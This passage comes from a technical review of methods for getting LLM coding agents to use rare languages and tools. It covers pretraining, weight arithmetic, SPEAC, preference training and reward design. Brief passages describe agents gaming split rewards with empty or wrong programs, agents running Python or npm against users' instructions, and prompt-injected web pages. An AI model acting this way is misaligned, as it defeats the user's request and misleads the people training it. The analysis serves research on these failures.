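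| Method | Gleam, HumanEval | Gleam, hard | MoonBit, HumanEval | MoonBit, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 6.5 | 0.4 | 11.0 | 0.9 |
| Manual in the prompt | 15.6 | 1.8 | 32.5 | 6.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 24.7 | 3.0 | 34.7 | 10.9 |
| Further pretraining | 33.0 | 12.5 | 41.6 | 25.9 |
| Further pretraining plus instruction transfer | 56.2 | 26.1 | 50.7 | 32.6 |

Further pretraining probably beat fine-tuning because it could use more text. Fine-tuning needed functions with a description, which came to 3.6 million tokens in Gleam. Further pretraining could use whole files and the documentation, which came to 28.3 million tokens.

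But further pretraining can damage a chat model's ability to follow instructions, so the researchers applied it to the base model. They then restored that ability by arithmetic on the weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

new weights = base weights after Gleam training + (chat model's weights − original base weights)

If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the chat model and 0.46 after Gleam training, its new value is 0.46 + (0.53 − 0.50) = 0.49. This takes almost no extra computation because the model's developer has already done the instruction training, but it works only if the developer has released both the base model and the chat model. With this method, the much smaller Qwen3-8B solved 22.3 percent of the hard Gleam problems, while a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B solved 3.9 percent.

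In the 8B model, the transfer also raised the number of MoonBit programs with syntax errors from 545 to 1,863, out of 7,360 attempts. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that a small model has too little capacity to hold both kinds of knowledge. The added weights might also have brought back patterns from familiar languages. Counting the rejected programs that contain Rust or Python syntax could test this.

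The paper describes the combined model as able to follow instructions, but its tests measured only whether functions were correct. Each prompt also included the function's first line in Gleam or MoonBit, which made the language clear. The results therefore don't show whether the model would use Gleam if asked to in an empty directory.

### Letting the model write something close to Python

All these methods change the model, but *Synthetic Programming Elicitation for Text-to-Code* by Mora, Wong and colleagues (2024) changes what the model is asked to write. It targets UCLID5, a language for describing a system and proving that it behaves correctly, which has only a few hundred public examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo produced no valid UCLID5 in 660 attempts, and their answers resembled a different language each time.

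The researchers then asked for Python that used an imaginary verification library. These answers were much more consistent, and many had the same structure. Mora and colleagues turned that structure into a restricted form of Python and built a method called SPEAC around it:

1. The model writes its program in the restricted Python.
2. A checker removes anything the restricted language doesn't allow and looks for contradictions. If the program declares `count` as a string of bits but sets it to the integer 0, the checker can drop the declaration and infer that `count` is an integer.
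3. Where the checker can't infer a repair, it leaves a hole for the model to fill. This can repeat up to five times.
4. A compiler translates the finished program into UCLID5.

SPEAC produced valid UCLID5 for 28 of 33 textbook problems with GPT-3.5 and for 24 with GPT-4. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 produced valid programs for 2 problems, and the best prompt with worked examples did so for 4. Showing the models the compiler's errors, without SPEAC, produced no valid programs. One of the authors judged 33 of SPEAC's 52 valid programs to be correct or nearly so. One traffic light program passed every check but made the light control whether a pedestrian was present.

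SPEAC takes advantage of the model's preference for Python. It resembles the Python generators that Opus wrote for Brainfuck, except that people design the compiler once and the model only has to describe the task. Each language needs its own compiler, which could be worth designing for a company's internal language but hardly for OCaml, which leading models already write well. SPEAC also doesn't suit a user who wants no Python anywhere in the process.

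### Training a model to follow the prompt

Activation steering can make a model follow its prompt more closely while it runs, but training can make the change permanent. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained four open models on passages with altered facts. In one passage, the English footballer Bobby Moore is American and Željko Komšić leads the United States. The preferred answer to a question about who leads Moore's country is Komšić, and the rejected answer is Charles III.

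Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a model on such pairs by reducing this loss:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)) − ln(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))])

Here p is the probability that the model gives an answer during training, p₀ is that probability before training, β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in p, and σ is the function used earlier for probes. The expression in square brackets is the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one.

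DPO can therefore directly change the odds of choosing one tool over another. Suppose a prompt asks for OCaml, the preferred answer is an OCaml program and the rejected one is a Python program. If training makes the OCaml program four times as probable and the Python program half as probable, the odds of OCaml over Python rise eightfold and the bracketed term is ln 8, or about 2.08. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.59.

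On questions about a single altered fact, Qwen2-7B followed the passage 24 percent of the time before this training and 74 percent after it. The other three models started between 36 and 62 percent and ended between 70 and 92 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone moved Qwen2-7B only from 24.0 to 24.8 percent. If the same is true of tools, a developer should train on rejected Python programs as well as good OCaml ones. But such a small change could also mean the fine-tuning was too weak for a fair comparison.

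Bi and colleagues also checked for side effects with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and scores changed by about two points at most. Its questions come without a passage, so it doesn't test whether the models became easier to mislead with text in the prompt. This is a risk for coding agents because a model that learns to accept whatever its prompt contains may also obey a malicious instruction in a web page.

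The study didn't test code, let alone rare toolchains. A version for tools would need balanced pairs, because if every prompt asked for OCaml, the model could reduce the loss by always writing OCaml, whatever the user wanted. The training set would also need prompts that ask for Python and reject OCaml, and prompts that name no language.

#### Ranking instructions

Xu and Wu offered instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches a model which source to obey when two disagree, as one explanation for why agents follow an outdated context file. A request for OCaml usually conflicts only with the model's habit, not with another instruction, so knowing which source ranks higher doesn't help much. Xu and Wu's experiment included no rare toolchains, so it doesn't show whether such training makes agents more likely to use them.

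#### Varying tools and rewards

Developers could also vary the tools and harnesses a model uses in post-training. An agent that always has Python and npm available has no reason to learn to work without them. Some practice tasks could run on machines without Python, and others could instruct the model to use pnpm, Dune or a shell other than bash. Developers would need to test whether this training carries over to tools it didn't include.

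The reward would need as much care as the tasks. A developer might give 0.8 for passing the tests and 0.2 for using the requested language, or might give a reward only when the agent does both:

| What the agent delivers | Separate rewards | Reward only for both |
|---|---|---|
| Working Python | 0.8 | 0 |
| OCaml that prints a fixed wrong answer | 0.2 | 0 |
| Working OCaml | 1 | 1 |

With separate rewards, an agent that is good at Python and bad at OCaml would get the most reward by ignoring the instruction. It could also get a little reward for an empty OCaml program, much as the Lua model did with its drafts. The stricter reward removes both incentives, but a model that rarely gets OCaml to work would seldom receive any reward, so it may need training in the language first.

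Neither reward depends on how the agent reached its result. To discourage detours through Python, a developer would also have to check the commands in the trajectory. That check should apply only to tasks where the user has ruled out Python, because in other tasks it would penalize useful experiments.

### What the tests leave out

Agnostics trains and tests OCaml by running a single file in `utop`, an interactive OCaml program, so the training doesn't involve Dune. Contest problems also don't require a model to install packages or read an existing project. In Wu and colleagues' sessions, GPT-5.5 had more trouble with files and the build than with OCaml itself, and this kind of training wouldn't address that. Until someone trains models on the build tools as well, helper libraries and a working `dune` file in the project may help an agent more than this training does.

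Good tests are scarce because someone who knows the language has to check them. In a sample of 346 carefully translated tasks, Giagnorio and colleagues still found problems in 14 task descriptions and 2 test suites. Agnostics avoids most of this effort by reusing the same tests in every language, but this works only for programs that read text and print a single correct answer.

The Pharo and no-resource studies report no scores for other languages after training, so it is unknown whether the models got worse at them. Both studies used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A team can keep the added weights separate and load them only for work in the rare language, which would limit any loss in other languages to projects that mix them with the rare one.

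### Would better skill change the agent's choice?

An agent that is better at a rare language should be less likely to abandon it. In the earlier example, an agent gives up on a language after three independent failures. With the untrained model's 0.4 percent success rate on hard Gleam problems, it would give up in 99 percent of tasks (0.996^3). With the best trained model's 26.1 percent, it would still give up and switch to Python in 40 percent of tasks (0.739^3).

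Improving a model's skill is less likely to help when the agent never tries the requested tool. `pnpm install` takes no more skill than `npm install`, yet developers report that agents told to use pnpm sometimes run npm. GPT-5.5 was almost as successful in OCaml as in Python, and still sometimes ran Python while working towards an OCaml solution. But better skill could weaken the preference indirectly, during reinforcement learning that lets the model choose the language. Once OCaml programs pass as often as Python ones, choosing Python no longer earns more reward.

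Researchers could measure how this training affects a model's choice of language without training new models, because Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues have released theirs. They could give Qwen3-4B and its OCaml-trained version the same tasks with three prompts, one naming OCaml, one naming Python and one naming no language, and count how many answers use each language.

The prompt that names no language is needed to interpret the others. Suppose training raised the model's use of OCaml on request from 50 to 91 percent. If its unprompted use also rose from 0.1 to 1 percent, the instruction would be no stronger than before, because it would multiply the odds of OCaml by about 1,000 both before and after training. All the improvement would come from a higher prior. If unprompted use stayed at 0.1 percent, the instruction would be about ten times stronger, and the model would have become better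 at following it as well as more skilled in OCaml.
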